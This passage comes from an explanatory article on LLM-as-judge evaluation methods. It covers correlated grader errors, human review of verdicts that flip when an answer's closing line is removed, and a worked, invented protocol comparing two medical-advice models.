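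A second model also helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the errors Jev was most confident about. The language models gave the same wrong verdict on 96.0% of them, compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Some of these "errors" may be mistakes in the human labels, but agreement between two models is weak evidence that both are right.

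The researchers also calculated how accurate grading would be if a decision model kept its confident verdicts and passed the rest to one of the inexpensive language models. Accuracy was at most 2.7 points higher than the best single grader's, even with the confidence cutoff chosen in hindsight. Such a system mainly saves money. Jev judged all 5,003 combinations for about 6 cents, while the language models cost 29 to 325 times as much with one call per criterion.

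### Human review of unstable verdicts

People can't check every verdict, so an evaluator has to choose which ones they see. One way is to grade each answer twice, once as written and once without its closing line, and send the verdicts that change to a person. Some will change only because grading varies from run to run, but these are still borderline cases where a careful reading is useful.

Reviewing only the answers that flipped can save a lot of money. In the RAND study, grading 47 essays took administrative assistants about five hours and cost $300, while GPT-4.1 graded them in 10 seconds for $0.19. At the assistants' rate, reviewing 600 answers would cost about $3,800, but reviewing the 8% that flipped would cost about $300. Physicians or lawyers would charge more.

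The reviewers need to know the subject. GPT-4.1's scores for the essays were closer to the experts' scores than the assistants' were, so sending its uncertain verdicts to those assistants could have made the results worse. Reviewers should also not see the grader's verdict, and should preferably read the version without the closing line, because that line might influence them too.

This method misses every error the grader makes on both versions. If the grader overlooks a wrong dose, it will probably overlook it with or without the closing line. So the reviewers also need a random sample of the verdicts that didn't flip.

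### A protocol for one evaluation

Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of two models gives better advice to patients starting a new medicine. Both models answer the same 300 questions. The rubric for each question has seven criteria, two of them essential, and an answer passes if it meets both essential criteria and at least three of the other five. Model A often ends its answers with a reassuring safety message, and model B seldom does. No criterion requires such a message.

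| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Save the rubric, the pass rule, the prompt and the grader's version, and use them unchanged for every answer. | Mostly reasoning. Without a fixed checklist, RULERS agreed slightly less with people on all four datasets, but each drop could be chance. |
| 2. Test the grader on good and bad answers, with and without the safety message, and repeat some identical answers. | Experiments show that graders react differently to the same cue. The design of the test rests on reasoning. |
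| 3. Grade each criterion in a separate call. | Mixed experiments. Separate calls reduced a halo effect in essays but did not consistently improve accuracy. |
| 4. Require a quotation for each required item marked as present, and reject headings and claims about the answer itself. | Experiments show that regrading with such rules removes much undeserved credit. They don't show how much each rule contributes. |
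| 5. Remove the safety messages from a copy of every answer and grade the copies in the same way. | Reasoning, supported by experiments in which added sentences changed verdicts. |
| 6. Have a pharmacist judge every answer whose result flips, plus a random sample of the others. | Reasoning. |
| 7. Report the pass rates from both versions and after the review. | Reasoning. |

In this invented example, removing the messages turns 26 of model A's passes into fails and 8 of its fails into passes. For model B, the numbers are 7 and 5. The pharmacist reviews these 46 answers and passes 14 of model A's and 6 of model B's.

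| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes, answers as written | 204 (68.0%) | 195 (65.0%) |
| Passes, without safety messages | 186 (62.0%) | 193 (64.3%) |
| Passes, after review of the flips | 192 (64.0%) | 194 (64.7%) |

Model A's lead of three points came from its safety messages, and after the review the models are practically tied. Grading both versions takes 8,400 calls, which would cost about $34 if each call cost as much as grading one of RAND's essays. If the pharmacist also reviews 54 stable answers, bringing the total to 100, and spends six minutes on each answer, the review takes ten hours.

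The 54 stable answers are a check for grading errors that the safety messages don't explain. If the pharmacist disagrees with the grader on five of them, about 9% of the stable results may be wrong. That is far more than the gap between the models, so the evaluator would need a larger random sample from each model before ranking them.
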